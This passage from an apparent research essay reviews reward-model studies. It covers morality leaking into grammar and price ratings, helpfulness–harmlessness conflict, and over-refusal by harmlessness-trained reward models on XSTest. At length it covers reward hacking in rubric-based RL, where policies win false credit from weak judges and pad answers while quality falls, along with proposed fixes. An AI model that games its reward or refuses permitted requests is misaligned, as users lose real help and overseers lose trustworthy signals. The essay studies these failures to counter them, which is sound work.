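Nobody knows how much warmth and respect ought to overlap, so a correlation between them is hard to judge. Morality and grammar are easier to judge because people can describe a terrible act in perfect English. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep the two separate. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of errors. The worst version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes."

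One group of 67 native English speakers rated the morality of the sentences from −10 to 10, and another group of 67 rated their grammar. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.05, so people did not mark down the grammar of sentences about immoral acts. The correlation was 0.46 for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water at 9.29.

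A second set of 68 sentences mentioned an object that had nothing to do with the act, such as a watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. The watch cost $25 in one version and $7,500 in another. This table shows how closely some of the models' ratings followed the right standard, and how closely they followed people's moral ratings of the acts:

| Model | Grammar ratings: human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: human moral ratings | Price ratings: actual price | Price ratings: human moral ratings |
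|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Models' moral ratings closely matched people's and were unaffected by grammar or price, but morality did affect some models' ratings of grammar and price. In the closed models, morality did not affect grammar ratings, though it did affect price ratings in some of the smaller ones, including the last two in the table. A model's size did not predict how much morality affected its grammar ratings.

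The price result is weaker evidence than the grammar result. Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices, not with people's estimates, so we don't know whether human raters would have kept morality out of their estimates. The scale also ran from about $0 to over $1,000,000, which puts even a $7,500 watch near the bottom.

Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammar ratings remained significantly correlated after Cho and colleagues controlled for how surprising each sentence was to the model. This control matters because immoral acts and grammatical errors are both unusual in text, and a model might give low ratings to any unusual sentence. The correlation was still 0.40 on a set of sentences chosen so that the ungrammatical ones were no more surprising than the others.

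They then looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations over 48 sentences about good acts, did the same for 48 about bad acts, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v, which they treated as the model's representation of morality. With v scaled to length 1, an intervention on an activation x has the form

x′ = x − a·(x·v)·v

If a is 1, this removes the part of x along v, an operation called ablation. If a is 2, it reverses that part. Cho and colleagues used reversal, which they called "double ablation", because plain removal had no reliable effect in their checks.

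In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected if v represents morality. It also made the grammar ratings more accurate, by an amount that varied between layers. The correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, did not change consistently.

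So the moral direction does affect the other ratings. *Value Entanglement* calls the result a repair, which slightly overstates it, because the signal was reversed rather than removed and 0.55 is the best result from many layers.

All of this concerns general language models, not reward models. But developers build reward models from language models, and Cho and colleagues found the same overlap in three models before any training on human feedback, so a reward model may start out with that overlap. The study doesn't show whether preference training would reduce or increase it.

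### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models from GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They report that the models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one.

Averaged over the tasks they list, the gap is almost entirely in harmlessness. Specialists in harmlessness scored about 71% on harmlessness tasks and mixed models about 61%. On helpfulness tasks the figures were about 51% and 50%. And the 71% hides a serious weakness, which is clear from XSTest, a benchmark with some prompts that a model should refuse and others that only look dangerous:

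| Preference accuracy on XSTest | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Prompts to answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Average of the two | 52.2% | 51.4% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness models preferred nearly every refusal, and the helpfulness models preferred nearly every answer. Only the mixed models learned much about which prompts to refuse and which to answer. On this benchmark, the mixed models' losses look like a consequence of learning when to refuse, though Tanwar and Atanasova interpret them as interference between objectives.

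Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons behind each objective by picking the 10% with the highest average activation on the relevant data. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness model lowered its score on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised its score on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in a helpfulness model lowered its helpfulness score by 7 points and raised its harmlessness score by about 5. They conclude that the neurons for one objective often suppress the other. Some of these gains could also come from damage that makes the model's choices more random. A model that prefers answers to refusals 90% of the time scores far below 50% when refusal is right, so choosing more randomly would raise its score.

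The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points, although each of those groups was about half as large as the shared group.

The two objectives might use a shared neuron in compatible or conflicting ways. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each task +1 if both copies moved its accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. Harmlessness tasks averaged −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, which is good evidence of conflict. Helpfulness tasks averaged −0.04, which is close to no effect.

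There is less evidence about larger reward models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM has a separate output for each attribute. Some of this overlap probably comes from the method, because directions found by contrasting better and worse responses will all point partly from worse to better.

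The components that contributed most to the reward were nearly the same for every quality in Skywork and more varied in ArmoRM. But when Nadaf swapped components between a preferred and a rejected response, the largest contributors were not the ones that changed the reward most. He tested only one pair per quality, which is too few to establish a general result but is a reason for caution. Two qualities can appear to share a mechanism because the same components add to both scores, even if those components don't cause the verdicts.

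### Estimating what a finished model rewards

A developer can also treat the reward model as a black box and ask which named features raise its scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark the dialogues in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression:

r(t) = α + β₁·t₁ + … + βₖ·tₖ + error

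Here t is a dialogue, each tⱼ is 1 if the dialogue has feature j and 0 otherwise, and α allows for differences between prompts. The "feature imprint" βⱼ is the number of points that feature j adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. In a small open-source reward model, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 afterwards, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

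When features overlap, it is hard to estimate the effect of one "when the other features stay the same." Revel and colleagues followed a common rule and dropped any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeded 5. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness alone would give correctness a factor of about 9, so the rule would drop one of the two. Dropping one keeps the regression stable, but the remaining feature's weight then reflects the effects of both.

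The imprints also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, which may have a halo of their own. The finished reward model contradicted the human choice on 26% of pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the human choice on the same pairs as the reward model. On pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that the reward model got right both times. Revel and colleagues suspect that some entries in the dataset are ambiguous, and also think that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the labellers'.

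### Parts without names

Other methods find the parts first and name them afterwards. The simplest is principal component analysis. A developer subtracts the model's internal numbers for each rejected response from those for the preferred one, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. Each component can serve as a small reward function, and a weighted sum combines them.

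This method makes its components uncorrelated, so their separateness is not a finding. Suppose warmth and respect, measured on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.8. The first component is then their sum, which accounts for 90% of the variance, and the second is their difference, which accounts for the other 10%. Neither component is warmth or respect. The first resembles an overall impression, and the second measures whether a reply is warmer than it is respectful, which would pick out the brisk reply to the grant applicant. The method doesn't name the components, so a developer has to look at responses that score high and low on each one, guess what it measures, and test the guess on new responses.

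A sparse autoencoder allows many more parts. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and learns to rebuild the activations from that list. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one in the middle of a Llama model, removed the later layers, and trained a reward on the features:

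r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + … + w_M·z_M

Each z is the strength of a feature, and each w is that feature's learned weight. The largest model, SARM-4B, has about 65,000 features (M), of which at most 192 are active for any response. Training uses ordinary comparisons and needs no attribute ratings.

SARM-4B scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. So a reward model can use unnamed parts without losing accuracy, and the parts SARM-4B learned seem to improve it.

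The feature labels are less reliable. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. It labeled one positively weighted feature as being about communication, privacy and ethical considerations. That feature's example passages include good advice about never requesting sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Zhang and colleagues point out that features with approving labels have positive weights and features with disapproving labels have negative ones. That is reassuring, but a label can match the sign of a feature's weight and still misdescribe what activates the feature.

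They also ran one intervention, changing the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe responses. This raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged. Changing a weight can affect only responses in which the feature is active, so the result shows that this feature is active mainly where it should be. The intervention doesn't test GPT-4o's labels, because the choice of feature didn't depend on them. A direct test would be to give people a label and ask them to predict which new responses activate the feature.

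### Shared and individual values

Ratings can also blur together because they pool people who want different things. Reward Basis Decomposition, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, introduced, splits a reward by person instead of by concept. The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w + δ_u)

where e(x, y) is the list of numbers that a Skywork reward model computes for the response, V is a small set of directions, w contains weights common to everyone, and δ_u is the user's own departure from them. A developer can set every δ_u to zero to see how much the individual terms contribute.

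On Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice, the shared direction predicted held-out choices about 3 points better than the original Skywork model. Dropping the individual terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and they gave no reliable benefit on PRISM, another such dataset.

To test whether their method could have found individual differences, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known and often opposite tastes. A user's own direction predicted that user's choices about 40 points better than someone else's direction did. So the method can detect strong differences, although it matched only about half of the invented users to the right tastes. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real people may differ in ways that are weaker or that the method can't represent.

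To find out what the shared direction represents, they compared it with directions for 11 concepts, such as confidence and formatting. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses that differed in that concept, and the average difference within the pairs gave the concept's direction. The shared direction matched seven of the 11 concepts better than random directions would, but the matches were weak.

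They then had a different model write the contrasting text for six of the concepts. The average cosine between the two versions of a concept was 0.67. It was 0.95 for "creativity" but −0.25 for "repetition", whose two versions pointed in somewhat opposite directions even though both sets of text looked correct. Anyone who uses such a direction to claim that a reward model rewards confidence should say which model wrote the examples.

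Evaluative concepts were especially hard to separate. "Safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, and five quality concepts spanned only about one and a half independent directions. When Eldagla and colleagues needed distinct tastes for their invented users, they kept one of these quality concepts and added stylistic ones.

### Is the overlap a mistake?

Morality affects Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings, and people's ratings show that this is a mistake. It is less clear that the overlap between warmth and respect is a mistake, because distinct properties can be correlated, as height and weight are, and correlation alone fits both views of thick concepts. A separabilist, who thinks that thick concepts have distinct components, might call the overlap a measurement flaw, while a defender of Inseparability might say that the model represents kindness correctly. On Elstein and Hurka's three-part analysis,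 warmth and respect could overlap because judging either requires a view about what is good for the applicant.

Varying the parts independently, as Cho and colleagues did, would be more informative. A developer could ask good writers for four replies to the grant applicant: warm and respectful, warm and condescending, cool and respectful, and cool and condescending. One group of people would rate the replies for warmth and another would rate them for respect. If people's ratings follow the intended differences and a reward model's do not, the overlap between warmth and respect in the model is a defect.

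If people's ratings overlap as well, the cause may be a halo effect. In that case the overlap should shrink when raters see only the passages relevant to the part they are rating. If it doesn't shrink, or if the writers can't produce a reply that readers find both warm and condescending, warmth probably depends on respect. For instance, a pet name may seem warm only when the rest of the reply treats the user as an adult.

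Developers can also check whether the parts are separate by reversing a direction inside the model. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, which means that morality had been interfering with them. A developer could do the same with a reward model's direction for respect. If the model's warmth ratings move closer to people's, respect had been interfering with them. If they become less accurate while ratings of unrelated things stay the same, the model was using respect to judge warmth, and people may be doing so too.

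Even a clean separation of warmth from respect wouldn't refute Inseparability, which says that description and evaluation can't be separated within a single concept. A more direct test would take readers who disagree about which grant reply is kinder and ask them how much attention each reply pays to the applicant's interests. If they agree about that, they share a description and differ only in how they evaluate it, as a separabilist would expect. If they split along the same lines as they did on kindness, even after precautions against a halo effect, that would favour the inseparabilist. But a separabilist could still reply that the word "interests" is itself evaluative.

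## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the listed parts?

Tests of whether warmth and respect stay separate use replies that nobody wrote to score well on either, whereas a policy in training is trained to produce replies that score well. Suppose a rubric for replies to the grant applicant gives credit for mentioning the eight months she spent on the application. Among ordinary replies, this is a fair sign of kindness, because a writer who mentions the eight months has usually thought about them. Once the credit becomes a reward, the policy can learn to open every reply with a sentence about the lost months and change nothing else. The criterion then stops predicting kindness, because the link depended on how people ordinarily write. Developers won't see this in advance if they measure preference accuracy on replies from before the training.

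### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about a set of attributes of the world and an AI system whose reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. According to a conference reviewer's rough summary of the theorem (NeurIPS, 2020), this happens if some region of the possible outcomes is arbitrarily bad.

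An invented example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a policy has ten units of effort to divide between warmth, w, and accuracy, a, and the reward counts only warmth. If the person's utility is ln w + ln a, an even split gives 3.2, nine units of warmth and one of accuracy give 2.2, and 9.99 units of warmth and 0.01 of accuracy give −2.3. Utility falls without limit as accuracy approaches zero. If utility is instead √w + √a, moving from an even split to all warmth lowers it only from 4.5 to 3.2. Leaving accuracy out of the reward does harm in both cases, but the harm is unlimited only when the person cannot tolerate a total lack of accuracy.

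The theorem is about optimisation that never ends, but developers stop training at some point, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review also records doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. So the theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from a short list, but no estimate of how much trouble a given training run will cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can help to let the reward refer to the full state of the world, or to let the person update the reward over time. Several of the remedies for rubrics resemble one of these changes.

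### How a listed part can get worse

Even a part that is on the list can decline. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when this happens. If s is the combined score that training maximises and r is any one quality, then after a small training step of size η

change in average r ≈ η · E[ Cov(r, s) ]

where Cov is the covariance between the quality and the score across the policy's own answers to a prompt, and E averages over prompts. The quality improves if the answers with higher scores also tend to have more of it. If they tend to have less of it, the quality declines.

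Suppose that among the policy's replies to the grant applicant, respect has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with warmth, perhaps because the warmest replies use pet names. If the score is warmth plus respect, the covariance of respect with the score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and respect improves. If warmth has three times the weight of respect, the covariance is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and respect declines even though it adds to the score.

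The same reasoning also explains how an attribute left out of the score can improve early in training and decline later. At first, the replies that mention the eight months are the attentive ones, so attentiveness rises with the score. Once every reply mentions them, that criterion no longer distinguishes between replies, and the remaining differences in score may come from something like the number of tips.

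Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in mathematics. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, eight of them improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and with the ninth, the model failed to learn. On a slightly larger Qwen3 model, only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy. The base model mattered at least as much as the aggregation rule. Accuracy is a base property that can be checked against the answer key, so a missing or vague criterion doesn't explain its decline.

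Their own method, COVER, raises the weight of an objective only when a covariance like the one above falls below a target. It slowed the decline in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but did not prevent it. Accuracy fell 14.9 points from its peak under the weighted sum, finishing at 35.8%, and 10.1 points with COVER, finishing at 43.5%.

### Measuring how a policy exploits its judge

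A policy trained on a rubric can exploit its reward in two ways. It can get credit for criteria it hasn't met, which is an error by the judge, or it can meet the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover, which is a fault in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because only the judge differs, any gap between the training reward and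 the panel's score comes from the judging rather than the rubric.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. Their exploitation rate is

(weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

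| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria can still be exploited, because training pushes the policy toward the other 17%. By the end of the medical run, most of the policy's new credits were false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.) also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, so some of its policies may have learned to exploit it too.

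HealthBench, an outside test, supports the finding for the weak judge. The score of the policy trained with that judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge ended at 31.6%.

The rates for the stronger judge are less certain. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts labelled, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit makes such errors less likely, but all three could still make the same mistake.

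Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer had left unsaid, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits. A criterion such as "takes the lost months seriously and leaves the next step to her" is prone to the most common error because it contains two requirements. Splitting it in two would help with that error but not the others.

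### What the rubric left out

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the policy's answers to medical prompts from before and after the policy was trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not.

When the panel worked without the rubric, it also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

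| Dimension | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall quality** | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics' weighting helps explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something ("contains" criteria) carried 90.2% of the weight, and most of them are base properties, such as whether the answer states a particular fact. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

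The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer might be misleading or irrelevant. The natural alternative is a catch-all criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", which requires the judge to assess the whole answer again.

A policy can earn a higher reward by writing longer answers, even if its error rate per claim stays the same. Suppose one answer makes 5 factual claims and meets 4 of 10 equally weighted criteria, a longer answer makes 20 claims and meets 8, and each claim in both answers has a 5% chance of being false.

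| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 20 |
| Rubric score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected false claims | 0.25 | 1 |
| Chance of no false claims | 77% | 36% |

The rubric score doubles while the expected number of false claims quadruples. (The last row assumes that errors are independent.) A developer could add an eleventh criterion, "contains no false claims", but it would need a weight of about 9.6, or 49% of the total, to give the two answers equal expected scores. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, criteria that required the judge to verify correctness carried 3.6% of the total weight.

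Their data fit this picture, including its fixed error rate. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more of the "contains" criteria made more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the rubrics caused the decline in quality.

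The comparison also supports undivided scoring less than it appears to. The judges working without the rubric were instructed to score five named dimensions before giving an overall score, to count false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. They were therefore using a fixed list of evaluative sub-concepts and combining them freely. The experiment compared many base properties with fixed weights to a few broad evaluations without fixed weights, and part of the result follows from the instructions. No people judged the answers, and a patient might value completeness more than these judges did. Still, all three judge models rated overall quality lower after training, and the large fall in conciseness scores matches the measured growth in length.

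Overall quality fell less on prompts whose rubrics gave penalties more weight. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, and the same policy's quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts. But the policy was trained on the other rubrics, not HealthBench's, so this difference can't show that training on better-balanced rubrics would have prevented the decline.

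### Overall reward models have the same problem

A policy can also exploit an undivided reward model, which gives one overall score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trace the measurement of this problem to 2023 work on undivided models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which predates most rubric training. When a policy trains against a learned reward model, a separate "gold" score that stands for true quality rises at first, peaks and then declines, while the learned reward continues to climb. Go and colleagues found the same weakness in undivided models, as did Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) with one of two base models.

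Evidence that policies exploit rubrics does not show that an overall score would be safer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only on rubric rewards, as did Yang, Guo and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy on both rubric rewards and overall scores, using the same judge, but they compared benchmark results and did not track how far reward diverged from quality. A fair test would use the same starting policy, prompts and judge for both runs, stop them at the same KL distance from that policy, and ask people who have seen neither score which answers are better.

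Until someone runs that test, the two designs are easier to compare by how they fail. An overall judge can mark down a fault that nobody listed, but its score doesn't show what went wrong. A rubric judge records a verdict on each criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues needed those verdicts to sort thousands of false credits by cause.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues think part of the problem is that the rubric never changes. A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary earns the credit for "well organised" on every prompt throughout training. They therefore ignore a new random selection of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

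On average this leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it makes some of the reward noisier. Let w be a criterion's weight and δ the amount by which an answer does better on it than the other answers to the same prompt. If each criterion has probability f of being left out, the answer's total lead shrinks on average by the factor 1 − f, and the variance of that lead is

f(1 − f) · Σ w²δ²

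where the sum runs over all the criteria. Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers each lead by 1. One owes its lead to a single criterion, and its variance is 0.25. The other gains 0.1 on each of ten criteria, and its variance is 0.025. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a much less reliable reward than broad improvement does. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why the method works and not as an established mechanism.

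They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The last three columns of this table give the average of Claude's scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model and subject | Best score at any step, no dropout | Late: no dropout | Late: 30% dropped | Late: 50% dropped |
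|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In every row, at least one of the two dropout rates improved the score, by up to 7 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, with a late score of 27.0 for the 8B model in medicine. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

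The first column of scores matters more to a developer, because stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropping criteria. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than any of the late averages with dropout. The comparison slightly favors the best score, since it is a maximum and the others are averages, but in science the gap is 10 points or more.

Finding that moment requires an independent measure of quality, and using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge costs about 20 times as much as using the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four of their main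 runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run.

Dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which raised the independent scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

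Neither version can put back anything the rubric omits, since every reduced rubric is drawn from the same list. Claude also scored the answers against rubrics, so these results are about over-fitting to a judge and a set of criteria. They don't show whether the answers improved in ways that no criterion covers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality, a third model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the first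 rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and the flawed answer does this but also places Paris in Asia.

An attack on the earlier rubric for the grant applicant might read: "Eight months is such a long time, and you've been so brave. Send me the reviewers' comments whenever you feel ready, and I'll put them into words you can follow." This reply takes the loss seriously, offers help with the comments, leaves the timing to her, avoids blaming her and is short, but it is condescending. A repair could forbid the phrase "words you can follow", but that is a base property, and the next attack would easily avoid it. Or the repair could require the reply not to talk down to her, which is an evaluative sub-concept. Repeated attacks will probably push a rubric for kindness towards evaluative sub-concepts.

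On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing the bad answers. The number of criteria hardly changed, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

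Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 real user queries. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, including all those that corrected for length or style. Some margins were narrow. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate was 42.4% with their rubrics and 42.2% with the best alternative. They did not track a gold score during training, so the evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect.

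The method's central step depends on an overall judgement, because the model that confirms a defect has to decide, without a rubric, whether the defect makes the whole answer substantially worse. If that model doesn't detect condescension, the rubric will never include it.

### Demanding evidence for each credit

The third remedy is for judges that give credit for missing content. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had received credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. After deletions that kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. So in most of these cases, the surrounding text alone was enough for the judge to give credit.

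Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. They use the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, they also revise the rubric by clarifying vague criteria and giving more weight to the types of criterion that the policy keeps failing.

MetaRubric raised three models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a test with known answers to questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points compared with ordinary training with a fixed rubric. Changing only the training algorithm achieved much of that gain, bringing each model to within 2 points of MetaRubric's result and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to within 0.2 points. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single run.

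Revising the rubric during training seems to have mattered more than the final rubric itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a new 4-billion-parameter policy on the final rubric without revising it further, the policy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8, while the full method reached 13.0. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's suggestion that people should update an incomplete reward as optimisation proceeds.

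### Keeping an overall score as a check

MetaRubric also includes scores for the answer as a whole. Leaving aside an extra reward for answers from which a small model can recover the relevant facts, its reward is

min(S, U) · (1 + Q)/2

S is the weighted rubric score. U is a judgement, from 0 to 1, of how well evidence supports the claims in the whole answer. Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision.

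In the example of the short and long answers, Q can't change the outcome by itself. Even if Q is 0 for the long answer, its reward is 0.8 · ½ = 0.4, the most the short answer can earn. The long answer falls behind only if U is also below 0.8, so the judge has to notice the false claim. Fan and Yoon kept Q in every version they tested, so nobody can tell from their results how much it contributes.

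Putting an overall score into the reward also lets the policy learn to exploit it, as Gao and colleagues described. A developer can instead keep the overall judgement out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop training. For a kindness rubric, people who haven't seen the rubric could compare the policy's current replies with its original ones every few hundred steps. If they begin to prefer the original replies while the rubric score is still rising, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the policy and ask them what the rubric missed.

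## Which concepts have been split successfully, and which resist it?

How much human checking a rubric needs depends on how much of the concept it covers. Researchers have broken appropriate refusal, harmfulness and politeness into detailed lists of parts. Politeness is the closest of these to kindness, and its list includes being kind.

### Refusals

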